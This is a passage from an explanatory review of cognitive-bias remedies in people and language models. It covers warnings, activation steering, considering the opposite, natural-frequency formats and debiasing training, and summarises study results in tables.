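This gives the highest score to a model that picks the first option half the time. But many questions had more than two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the first only 36.8% of the time and score 0.74.

In the social family, the instruction came close to giving away the answer. One question mentions a British friend and a Japanese friend at a gathering and asks which was the rude guest. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and the instruction was to answer "unknown" if unsure. A model that always answered "unknown" would get all such questions right, but it would fail whenever the text did identify the guest. Huang and colleagues recommend prompts like this as effective and without drawbacks, but the improvement alone can't show that models didn't get worse at questions the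 text does answer.

The information-processing instruction is the fairest test of a warning because it identified the influence and described it as irrelevant. The instruction had almost no effect, which is consistent with AwaRe's failure to reduce order bias.

### Activation steering

Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by changing the models' activations directly. They gave Llama and Qwen pairs of prompts, one encouraging a mental shortcut and the other discouraging it. Averaging the difference in activations gave a direction, v, for each family. While the model ran, they subtracted a multiple of it from the activations, h, at one layer:

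new h = h − α × v

A larger α means stronger steering. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%.

Random directions reduced bias about as well as learned ones. Huang and colleagues compared each learned direction with 100 random ones of the same length at α = 1.5. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the eight comparisons, which covered four families and two models, and in three of them the random directions reduced bias slightly more. Huang and colleagues accept that this is consistent with a general disturbance of the model. They still argue that the learned directions capture something about bias, because those directions did 1.6% better on average.

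The evidence that steering left Llama's other abilities intact comes from α = 0.1, where Llama lost less than one point on average over 25 benchmarks but bias fell by only 5% to 9%. The larger reductions in Llama required α between 1.6 and 3.0. In Qwen, steering against judgment biases at α = 2.2 lowered scores by 19 points on average, and by 50.5 points on a medical exam. In a preliminary test, question-answering accuracy fell to zero at α = 1 and above. A model this disrupted may stop giving the biased answer because it can no longer answer properly, so the 26% to 32% figure is weak evidence that steering corrects bias.

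### Usable information or a push in one direction

A warning is most useful when it gives the reasoner a fact about the problem to act on. AwaRe came close to this with the bandwagon effect, because naming the effect identified a sentence that a judge of quality could ignore. An order-bias test has no such sentence, because the two answers have to appear in some order.

Other warnings, such as "People are often too sure of their answers," give only the direction of the bias. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of hard and easy questions. It states 80% confidence on the hard ones and gets 60% right, and states 90% on the easy ones and gets 90% right. If the warning lowers every stated confidence by 10 points, average confidence falls from 85% to 75%, which matches average accuracy. But the model is still 10 points overconfident on the hard questions and now 10 points underconfident on the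 easy ones. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, had the same doubt about feedback and listing contrary reasons.

A directional warning can also seem to reduce anchoring when it only shifts the answers. In the marketing-budget example, the average answer was 40% without an anchor, 52% with the high anchor and 31% with the low one. Suppose the warning "Numbers in a question can raise your estimate" lowers both anchored answers by 8 points, to 44% and 23%. An experimenter who tested only the high anchor would conclude that the warning worked. But the two answers are still 21 points apart, so the anchoring score remains 0.30, and the low-anchor answer has moved further from 40%.

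When Jhang told Qwen3-8B that the number was random, its answers still followed the anchors almost completely. This kind of warning should work better, because it applies to high and low anchors alike.

Some newer models may overcorrect for hindsight bias. The reversed hindsight bias that Jhang found could arise if models told to set an outcome aside discount it too heavily, though the cause is unknown. Warning such a model about the human form of the bias could make its error larger.

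## Do thinking procedures such as considering the opposite help?

People who are warned that they may be wrong still have to work out what to do about it. A thinking procedure gives them a specific step, such as writing down reasons against their answer. This step was one of the two remedies that worked in Fischhoff's review of overconfidence.

### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Everyone first answered ten questions by choosing an answer and stating how likely it was to be right. Before answering each of ten more questions, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason.

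The researchers analyzed results from 68 people. In the first round, their confidence averaged 72.0% and their accuracy 62.9%, so they were overconfident by 9.1 percentage points. When they listed reasons, their confidence fell to 69.7% and their accuracy rose to 66.9%, which left them overconfident by 2.8 points. The rise in accuracy could be due to chance.

Koriat and colleagues also measured how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. This measure doubled, from 0.009 to 0.018, but the increase was not statistically significant, so people may just have become less confident without getting better at telling which of their answers were right.

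A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which kind of reason mattered. They chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each, before stating their confidence.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One for | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One against | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

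Only writing a reason against their answer significantly improved people's calibration, a measure of how closely confidence matched accuracy at each level of confidence. The drop in average overconfidence could be due to chance. People also found the task hard, and the researchers had to exclude 11 of the 66 people in that group because they had written only or mostly reasons supporting their answer. Extra effort can't explain the improvement, because writing a supporting reason also takes effort and changed almost nothing.

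Koriat and colleagues were surprised that writing one reason for an answer and one against it didn't help. They noticed that the reasons against often just qualified the reasons for. Asking another 44 people to write both reasons before choosing an answer didn't help either.

### How a first answer narrows the search

Koriat and colleagues propose that once someone leans toward an answer, she looks for evidence that supports it and neglects the rest. On this account, asking her for a contrary reason brings up something her search left out, while asking for a supporting reason adds nothing because she has already thought of one.

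People may give little weight to the reasons against their answer even after listing them. In the first experiment, confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.66) but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. Listing reasons seems to have lowered confidence overall, while the supporting reasons still determined which answers people were most sure of.

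People can also overlook things without favoring any answer. Soll and colleagues describe a study in which business students listed their objectives in choosing a summer internship. When the researchers showed them a longer list compiled from other people's answers, the students checked an average of 15 objectives as relevant, only about half of which they had thought of themselves.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared asking people to consider the opposite possibility with asking them to be fair. Stafford (2017) describes their experiment in *How to overcome bias*. People with strong views for or against the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. The researchers asked some of them to weigh the evidence as impartially as a judge or juror, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if its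 results had pointed in the other direction.

Asking people to be fair made no difference, and they still thought the evidence supported their own side. Those who considered the opposite didn't rate the studies they agreed with more highly, and their views didn't become more extreme. Considering the opposite also worked better than trying to be fair in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

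An experimenter can show a model the reversed study rather than ask it to imagine one. The experimenter keeps the description of the methods, reverses the results, and asks the model to rate the methods in a fresh conversation. If the model rates them differently than it did in the original study, its judgment of the methods depends partly on the results.

### Arguing against an anchor

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) explains anchoring in a similar way. When someone is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, she first considers whether 40,000 could be right, and thinks of Mercedes and BMWs. These expensive cars are still on her mind when she makes her own estimate.

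To test whether considering the opposite reduces anchoring, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and dealers. He told some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others 5,000 marks. He asked whether this was too high or too low, and then what the car was worth. Before asking half of them for a valuation, he also mentioned that a friend thought the price too high (or too low) and asked what argued against the price. The last column below shows the gap between the valuations given after the high and low anchors, divided by the 2,200 marks between the anchors.

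| | Anchor of 2,800 | Anchor of 5,000 | Gap | Anchoring score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Counter-arguments | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

Arguing against the price removed about two-thirds of the effect, even though these were experts with the car in front of them. But the friend's opinion was itself a reason to move away from that price, so the experiment needed another group who heard the opinion without having to give arguments. Some evidence suggests that the arguments mattered. Among experts given the high price, those who thought of more arguments gave lower valuations, though this link was weak and didn't appear with the low price.

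In a second study, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to estimate the chances of two political events in Germany, after comparing each with a supposedly random anchor of 20% or 80%. Some students first listed three arguments that the event would happen, others listed three that it wouldn't, and the rest listed none. Arguments for the event raised the estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever anchor the student had seen, but the anchor's effect didn't shrink significantly.

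This suggests that arguments shift estimates separately from the anchor rather than cancelling its effect. They can also shift estimates too far. Students who saw an anchor of 80% and argued against the event gave lower estimates, relative to the average for the question, than students who saw an anchor of 20% and argued for it. With about ten students in each group, that reversal may be due to chance. Still, Mussweiler and colleagues accept that the procedure can distort an accurate judgment if the suspected bias is absent.

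One proposed advantage of these procedures over ordinary correction is that people don't need to know the direction or size of the bias. In both studies, though, the experimenter chose what people should argue for or against, so nobody had to remember the strategy or recognize when to use it.

### When counter-reasons are hard to find

Asking people for more reasons can make their bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, had students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers told most of the students who had won, and asked some of those students to list ways the other side could have won. In the second of two experiments, 79 students then estimated how likely a win for one side would have seemed to someone who didn't know the result. Students who had been told the result estimated this for the winning side.

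| Knew the result | Counter-reasons requested | Average probability of a win |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 48.3% |
| Yes | None | 58.2% |
| Yes | 2 | 54.3% |
| Yes | 10 | 68.0% |

Knowing the result raised the estimate by about 10 points, and trying to list ten counter-reasons doubled that rise. Listing two made the rise slightly smaller, but the difference could have been due to chance. Students found it much harder to produce ten reasons than two. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the other side had few ways to win.

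*Debiasing the hindsight bias* describes a similar experiment that counts against the idea that the later reasons were simply weak. Listing 12 ways that a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently increased hindsight bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, whose bias tended to shrink. The longer lists in Koriat and colleagues' first experiment may have done no harm because they didn't feel hard to write. People gave about three reasons per question and had no quota to meet.

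Evidence from professional work is limited. Featherston, Shlonsky and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making*, found only four relevant studies. The one that tested considering the opposite reported no effect on decisions. An online course and a nomogram (a chart for calculating a result) reportedly reduced errors.

### Procedures that set the size of the correction

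A counter-reason shows which way to move an estimate but not how far. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step procedure that does both. An editor forecasting a novel's sales chooses a class of similar books, finds their average sales and how widely sales vary, and makes her own intuitive forecast. She then judges how well such forecasts predict sales, and moves hers toward the average accordingly. In its simplest form, the last step is:

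corrected forecast = class average + predictability × (intuitive forecast − class average)

Suppose similar novels sell 10,000 copies on average, an editor expects a new one to sell 50,000, and predictability is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrected forecast is 10,000 + 0.3 × 40,000, or 22,000 copies. The correction takes into account the record of other books, which her first impression left out. Kahneman and Tversky had some experience using their methods but had not evaluated them systematically.

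In 1982, Lola Lopes proposed "procedural debiasing" for problems that call for Bayes' rule. She too wanted to teach people a better procedure for making the judgment.

### Tests on language models

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from a forecasting game, running each prompt 30 times. For one question, the models had to predict Sunday's temperature in Ottawa. Every version of the prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and some added a prediction of 60°F from "Tom" or 76°F from "Sally". A higher hint went with a higher answer in all but 11 of 162 comparisons. Some of this movement may be reasonable, because another person's forecast can be evidence.

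Lou and Sun found that step-by-step reasoning, thinking about principles, an instruction to ignore the hint, and reflection were not enough to remove the effect. Reflection seems closest to considering the opposite, but a general request to reflect doesn't ask for reasons against a particular number. They conclude that the model needs hints from several angles. In the Ottawa example, the user could show the model both Tom's and Sally's predictions. The user would then have to find the missing evidence, whereas Koriat and colleagues' volunteers found it themselves.

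Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. Some questions followed the usual two steps, such as asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. Others began with an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. The share of questions with a clear anchoring effect ranged from 60.5% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to 22.0% in Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model.

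None of the remedies tested eliminated anchoring, but reasoning helped most. The comparison between models supports this only weakly. DeepSeek-R1, the other reasoning model, showed anchoring on 25.0% of questions, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, showed it on 27.3%. These models also differ in many ways besides reasoning. A long chain of thought may also contain no objections to the first number. If Koriat and colleagues' results carry over to language models, a chain that only builds a case for that number should do little good.

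Huang, Bie and colleagues intervened on models' activations and traced the anchor's influence to early layers. They suggest diluting that influence by adding more balanced information to the prompt. Accurate reasons against the anchor could provide that balance.

In a debate prompt, one copy of a model argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides. The human results suggest keeping the two copies in separate conversations. A model that writes both cases in one reply may produce objections that merely qualify its first argument, as people did when they wrote one reason for and one against. A copy given only the question and its assigned side has no earlier argument to qualify, though the judge still has to decide between two fluent cases.

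### Objections that come too easily

A model can write a tenth counter-reason as easily as a second, so it shouldn't repeat the mistake of Sanna and colleagues' students, who seem to have taken the difficulty of listing many counter-reasons as evidence against the alternative. But difficulty can be useful information. Someone who knows that the Sabines lived near Rome will rightly struggle to argue that they lived in India. A model may write a convincing paragraph for India anyway. That paragraph then becomes part of the input for its final answer, which may lead the model to abandon a correct one.

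The risk of abandoning right answers matters more for accurate models. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and asking it for objections makes it abandon 10% of its right answers. It loses eight, so it must correct eight of its 20 wrong answers to break even. If it had started with 95 right answers, it would lose nine or ten and end up less accurate even if it corrected all five wrong ones. A test of the procedure should count both the right answers abandoned and the wrong answers corrected.

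### One anchor from start to finish

In the marketing-budget example, the average answer was 40% without an anchor, 52% with the high anchor of 80% and 31% with the low anchor of 10%, for a score of 0.30. With the high anchor, the experimenter now also asks the model for two reasons why 80% may be too high, and with the low anchor, for two reasons why 10% may be too low. The model must give these reasons before its answer, because it produces text in order and later reasons can't change an answer it has already given.

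With the high anchor, the model might write that most customers buy in shops and that search advertising already works well. Suppose the average answers are now 45% and 36%, which are 9 points apart. The score falls to 9/70, or about 0.13, and both answers are closer to 40%.

The experimenter then makes similar requests without an anchor. Suppose two reasons for a smaller share lower the answer from 40% to 33%, and two reasons for a larger share raise it to 45%. The anchored answers also moved 7 points down and 5 points up, so the arguments had their usual effect, which happened to oppose the anchor. If a weaker anchor had raised the average only to 42%, the same request for reasons for a smaller share would have lowered it to 35%, which is further from 40% than 42% is.

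She could instead ask for two reasons the share might be larger and two reasons it might be smaller, whatever the anchor. If this works, the unanchored answer should stay near 40% and the anchored answers should move toward it. The improvement may be small, because asking for one reason of each kind did not help in Koriat and colleagues' study.

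## Does restating a problem, for example in natural frequencies, remove the error?

Asking people for reasons their answer might be wrong won't help if they don't know how to calculate the right one. Most of the physicians who got the breast-cancer problem wrong may not have known how. Unlike removing misleading material, restating the problem keeps all the information and puts it in a form that is easier to use. This makes people several times as likely to solve problems of this kind, though most still fail.

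### The screening problem in percentages and in counts

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, use a version of the problem with slightly different figures. Among forty-year-old women who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The X-ray is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of the women without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Bayes' rule gives:

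chance of cancer = (0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 ÷ 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

This takes a subtraction to find the 99% without cancer, two multiplications, an addition and a division.

Natural frequencies state the same facts as counts from one population. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* sets them out in full for 1,000 women:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
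|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative test | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, and 8/103 is again about 7.8%. Someone who knows there are 8 true positives and 95 false positives only has to add and divide, because whoever made the counts has already done the subtraction and both multiplications. Base-rate neglect does no harm here, since the counts already reflect the fact that only 10 women in 1,000 have cancer.

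Unlike natural frequencies, percentages of people don't include the sizes of the groups they describe. If 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it test positive, the reader still has to account for the very different sizes of the two groups to combine the percentages.

### How much counts help people

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. The students solved two versions of each of 15 problems, a week apart. Some versions used probabilities and others used counts. Some gave three figures (the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate), while others gave two (how many test positive, and how many have cancer and test positive). The researchers accepted an answer only if it was exactly right and the written working showed a valid method, though they overlooked slips in the final division.

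| | Three figures | Two figures |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 16% solved | 28% solved |
| Natural frequencies | 46% solved | 50% solved |

In a second study, 15 students worked on 1,080 problems, half stated in probabilities and half in percentages of people. They used a valid method on 66 of the probability problems and 60 of the percentage problems, so percentages worked no better than probabilities.

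Using counts instead of probabilities reduced some mistakes but not others. When the problem gave three figures, students answered with the detection rate 67 times when they saw probabilities and 36 times when they saw counts. They subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate 30 times with probabilities and four times with counts. But when the problem gave two figures, they answered with the share of all women who both have cancer and test positive 97 times in each format. A student who answers "8 out of 1,000", for example, has found the right 8 women but divided by all women instead of by those who test positive.

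*When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) tried to reconcile twenty years of this research in a meta-analysis, published in full in 2017. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports its averages: 4% of people solved a problem in probabilities and 24% solved it in natural frequencies. These results are less impressive than the Salzburg figures. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's students may have done better partly because they had to write out their reasoning. Weber and colleagues also found that many people go wrong by converting natural frequencies back into probabilities, which restores the steps that the counts had removed.

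Experts also benefit when problems are restated as counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians given counts answered correctly 46% of the time, and *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* lists similar benefits for patients, judges and managers.

Most real reports use percentages, so people also need to learn to convert them into counts themselves. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) compared a computer tutorial that taught people to turn probabilities into counts with one that taught them to put probabilities into Bayes' rule. Both groups could apply their training to new problems, but the people who learned to use counts did better immediately afterward and kept more of the skill. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a course for 160 gynecologists. Before the course, 21% could work out the chance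 of cancer from probabilities, and afterward 87% could. The course combined a lesson with a new format, so the improvement is a poor estimate of what the format would do alone.

### Evolved counting or visible sets

Researchers agree that natural frequencies help people but disagree about why. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that the mind evolved to handle counts, because people and animals learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time. They imagine a physician in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a new disease. If 8 of the 10 had a certain symptom and so did 95 of the others, she needs only those two numbers to judge how likely the next patient with the symptom is to have the disease. Percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century. On this view, people can do poorly on problems stated as probabilities because of the format, so their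 errors don't show that they are incapable of the reasoning.

The rival account is that counts help by making nested sets visible. A set is nested when it lies wholly inside another, as the 8 women with cancer who test positive lie inside the 103 who test positive. Once people see this, they can work out the answer. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer point out that if the mind evolved to handle counts, using them should be automatic, whereas analyzing nested sets takes deliberate thought. They found that differences in how people process information predicted how well they solved such problems, which fits the nested-sets account better.

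Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found something similar among 342 college students: counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. This is awkward for the evolutionary account, because an evolved ability shouldn't depend on being good at school arithmetic. Its defenders could reply that reading printed numerals is also a school skill, unlike learning from patients met in person.

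The Salzburg results can also support either side. Students given two figures got the same two facts in both formats, yet solved 28% of the problems with probabilities and 50% with counts, so having fewer figures to combine can't be the whole explanation. But "a 10.3% chance of a positive test" and "a 0.8% chance of cancer and a positive test" don't make it obvious that the second group is part of the first. The questions also differed, since the probability version asked for one woman's chance of cancer and the count version asked how many women out of how many. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, a review of the dispute, criticizes the label "frequency format" for hiding the difference between using whole numbers and arranging them as parts of a whole.

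The two accounts lead to different predictions for a language model. If counts help people because our ancestors learned from cases they met one by one, they should help a model only by reducing the arithmetic, because a model has no such history. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggest that neural networks also learn from how often events occur, which loosely describes pretraining, but a tally in a prompt is not a long series of training examples. If counts help because they make the sets visible, any wording that shows which group lies inside which should help a model that confuses the groups, even if the figures are percentages.

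### Miles per gallon

Restating can also help where there are no sets to see. Suppose one driver replaces a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20, and another goes from 34 to 50. The second change looks much bigger, but if both drive the same distance, the first saves more fuel. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll named this mistake the MPG illusion in 2008. Fuel use per 100 miles is 100 divided by miles per gallon:

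| Change | Gallons per 100 miles, before and after | Gallons saved |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 mpg | 6.25 to 5.00 | 1.25 |
| 34 to 50 mpg | 2.94 to 2.00 | 0.94 |

Over 10,000 miles, the first driver saves 125 gallons and the second 94. As in the screening problem, someone else has already done part of the calculation, here the divisions, and only the subtraction is left. But the better unit depends on the question. Miles per gallon is more useful to a driver who has ten gallons in the tank and wants to know how far she can go.

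### Tests on language models

In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues state that natural frequencies reduce base-rate neglect in language models as well as in people, but they cite earlier work and don't test the claim themselves. The classic screening problem would be a poor test because so many papers and textbooks discuss it that a model may have learned the answer, 7.8%, in pretraining. A sound comparison needs new stories and numbers.

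Jhang came close to running one, with 24 newly written scenarios that gave the figures either as probabilities or as natural frequencies out of 10,000. The planned measure comes from writing Bayes' rule in terms of odds and taking logarithms:

log odds after the test = log odds before the test + log(detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

If the base rate changes and the test stays the same, the log odds after the test should change by the same amount as the log odds before it. When the log odds after the test are plotted against those before it, a perfect reasoner's answers form a line with a slope of 1, while the answers of someone who ignores the base rate entirely form a line with a slope of 0. Jhang planned to test whether counts gave a steeper slope than probabilities.

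The models' slopes were already near 1, which left little room for counts to improve them, so Jhang dropped the comparison from the formal tests. Format can't have mattered much on these problems, which the models solved almost perfectly in either form, though it may matter on others. A difference would also have been hard to interpret, since the natural frequencies saved the models some arithmetic.

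Roberto Araya's *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025) tested whether models could restate a problem themselves. Araya gave Gemini and ChatGPT a puzzle about a hidden card and two animals who disagree about it, and told them to consider Gigerenzer's natural-frequency strategy. Gemini imagined 100 scenarios but went back to percentages partway through, so it didn't properly restate the problem, and it reached the right conclusion by a faulty argument. ChatGPT didn't need the restatement, because it solved the puzzle correctly with Bayes' rule before solving it again with 1,000 imaginary cases. With one puzzle and two models, this is an anecdote, though Gemini's return to percentages resembles what Weber and colleagues saw in people.

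Jhang's follow-up experiments are more informative because they used four models that answered without reasoning first: Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6. Some problems gave two groups' success rates and asked for the overall success rate, while matching problems asked the same question but gave failure rates. For example, if 60% of patients are in a group with a 50% success rate and the rest are in a group with a 30% success rate, the overall success rate is 42%. The answer is the same if the problem gives failure rates of 50% and 70%.

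When the models answered directly, their answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 points on average. When Jhang asked them to work through the arithmetic first, the difference disappeared. The same request cut their average error on problems that require Bayes' rule from 5.1 points to 0.8. So format can affect a model that answers directly, and working through the arithmetic first can remove the effect. In an earlier round with similar problems, gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, was off by less than half a point on average regardless of how Jhang asked for the answer.

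Some restatements increase models' errors. Jhang asked the four models to answer on a scale of 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100, so that 50% became 6.5 or 7.5. On problems with percentages, the average error rose by 6.8 points on either scale. On problems with counts, it rose by 8.2 points on the 0-to-13 scale and 11.5 on the 0-to-15 scale. These scales contain the same information as percentages but add a conversion, whereas natural frequencies simplify the calculation for people.

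On the percentage problems, changing the scale cut the share of responses that repeated a figure the model had just read from 31% to about 1%, even though errors grew. Using counts with the ordinary 0-to-100 scale also reduced repetition, to 5% of responses. This isn't evidence that the models understood counts better, because no valid answer on that scale can repeat a count above 100.

### A test that would settle it

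Nobody seems to have published a sound test of whether natural frequencies help a language model that makes base-rate errors. Such a test should start with models that solve some but not all of the problems in percentages, because Jhang's strongest models had no room to improve, and Chapman and Liu's results suggest that a very weak model might not be able to use the counts.

The problem should use new figures, chosen so that each common mistake leads to a different answer. Suppose 3% of a factory's pumps are faulty, and an alarm goes off for 70% of the faulty pumps and 12% of the sound ones. If the alarm goes off, the chance that the pump is faulty is 0.021 ÷ 0.1374, or about 15%. A model that answers 70% has given the detection rate, one that answers 2% has given the share of all pumps that are faulty and set off the alarm, and one that answers 58% has subtracted the false-alarm rate from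 the detection rate.

The experimenter would then write several versions of the problem, all of which ask for the answer as a percentage:

| Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Three percentages | 3% are faulty; the alarm goes off for 70% of faulty pumps and 12% of sound ones |
| Three counts | 300 of 10,000 are faulty; the alarm goes off for 210 of the 300 and 1,164 of the other 9,700 |
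| Two percentages | The alarm goes off for 13.74% of pumps; 2.1% are faulty and set it off |
| Two percentages, visible sets | The alarm goes off for 13.74% of pumps, and that 13.74% includes the 2.1% that are faulty and set it off |
| Two counts | The alarm goes off for 1,374 of 10,000 pumps, of which 210 are faulty |

If the model does better with two percentages than with three, it benefits from having less to calculate. If it improves again when the wording makes clear how the groups relate, it had been confusing them. If it does better still with two counts than with two percentages in that clearer wording, whole numbers themselves help.

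She should run every version twice, once telling the model to give only the answer and once letting it write out its working. If counts help only when the model has to answer at once, a calculator or a chain of thought would work as well, provided the model picks the right formula. Counts would be more useful if they also helped when the model can write out its working, especially when the figures are scattered through a long inspection report. But someone would then have to find the figures and convert them to counts, and if the model does this, it can make its usual mistake at that step instead.

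## Does debiasing training in people last and carry over to new problems?

A clearer format helps people solve the problem that uses it, but the next problem may come in percentages again. Training is meant to help people reason better wherever the error could occur. For this to work, the effect has to last (retention) and carry over to problems they didn't practice (transfer). Near transfer is improvement on new problems that resemble the trained ones, and far transfer is improvement on problems that differ in content, format or setting. Researchers have found retention over two or three months and a fair amount of near transfer, but little evidence of far transfer.

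### Teaching the law of large numbers

The most encouraging early results came from Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*. They taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble its population. Some people read a four-page explanation of the rule that used an urn of gumballs, 70% blue and 30% red. Others saw how to apply the rule to three example problems, all about things that can be measured objectively, such as sports results.

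Everyone then wrote answers to a range of everyday problems. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each day, losing on the left one and winning on the right one. An old man who has played them for years tells him that the right one is fixed so that he'll lose. Keith decides the old man is wrong. A good answer points out that Keith has seen only a few plays.

Both kinds of training made people use statistical reasoning more often and use it better. People trained with examples improved just as much on types of problems the examples hadn't covered. Fong and colleagues concluded that people reason with abstract rules and that teaching can improve those rules directly.

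But the trained groups also got a hint. Their instructions, unlike the control group's, ended by saying that they might find the law of large numbers helpful in many of the problems, so they had less need to notice for themselves that the rule applied. The hint can't explain everything, because a further experiment found that formal training in statistics could help people even when the researchers tested them completely outside the context of that training. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, also report large effects from graduate training in psychology and medicine, though that training takes years.

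Fong and Nisbett (1991) tested whether the effects of a short lesson last. According to *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015), people learned the law of large numbers in one of two subject areas and took tests in both. They did equally well in both areas immediately afterward, but two weeks later they did better in the area they had studied. Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, raised another doubt about the same results. The improvement was statistically significant, but most of the college students didn't apply the rule to the problems even after training.

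### Experts outside their field

Long practice doesn't guarantee transfer either. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues point out in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015) that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very accurately but are overconfident about general-knowledge questions. The two findings come from separate studies, and overconfidence grows with question difficulty, so the contrast may exaggerate the failure to transfer. Still, years of daily feedback about rain evidently didn't teach the forecasters to doubt their judgments in general.

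Experts can also be biased in their own field. Physicians, like patients, change their preferences between equivalent treatments when a description gives survival rates instead of death rates. Philosophers trained in logic reverse their judgments on similar moral dilemmas just as academics without that training do.

### A detective game and a video

By the 2010s, many researchers had turned from training to incentives and to redesigning the choices people face. Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single training session could be more effective than its reputation suggested. Their sponsor, a US intelligence research agency, chose six biases that affect its analysts' work.

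The first experiment covered bias blind spot (the tendency to see yourself as less biased than others), confirmation bias (gathering or interpreting evidence in ways that favor what you already believe) and the fundamental attribution error (blaming someone's character for behavior that the situation explains). The second covered anchoring, projection (assuming that other people think and feel as you do) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, as people did with the engineers and lawyers).

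The researchers randomly assigned people to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbor and makes decisions that tend to bring out the biases. After each level, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased her decisions were and does practice problems. So the games used all four of Fischhoff's steps for perfectible judges. The videos explained the biases and suggested remedies but gave no practice or personal feedback.

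Everyone took a test before training, another right after it, and a third online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 in the second. Each test used different questions. The table shows how far overall bias scores fell from the first test.

| | People at follow-up | Game, right after | Game, at follow-up | Video, right after | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (8 weeks) | 196 | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
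| Experiment 2 (12 weeks) | 192 | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

In both experiments, about three-quarters of the game's immediate effect lasted. Results for individual biases varied more. The next table gives effect sizes, which are the average change divided by the spread of people's scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Bias | Game, right after | Game, at follow-up | Video, right after | Video, at follow-up |
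|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

The researchers also tested whether people could recognize the biases and tell them apart. Right after training, the video group outscored the game group on this test, 69 to 59 out of 100 in the first experiment and 74 to 63 in the second. Yet the game group's own answers were less biased overall, so recognizing a bias is evidently a different skill from avoiding it.

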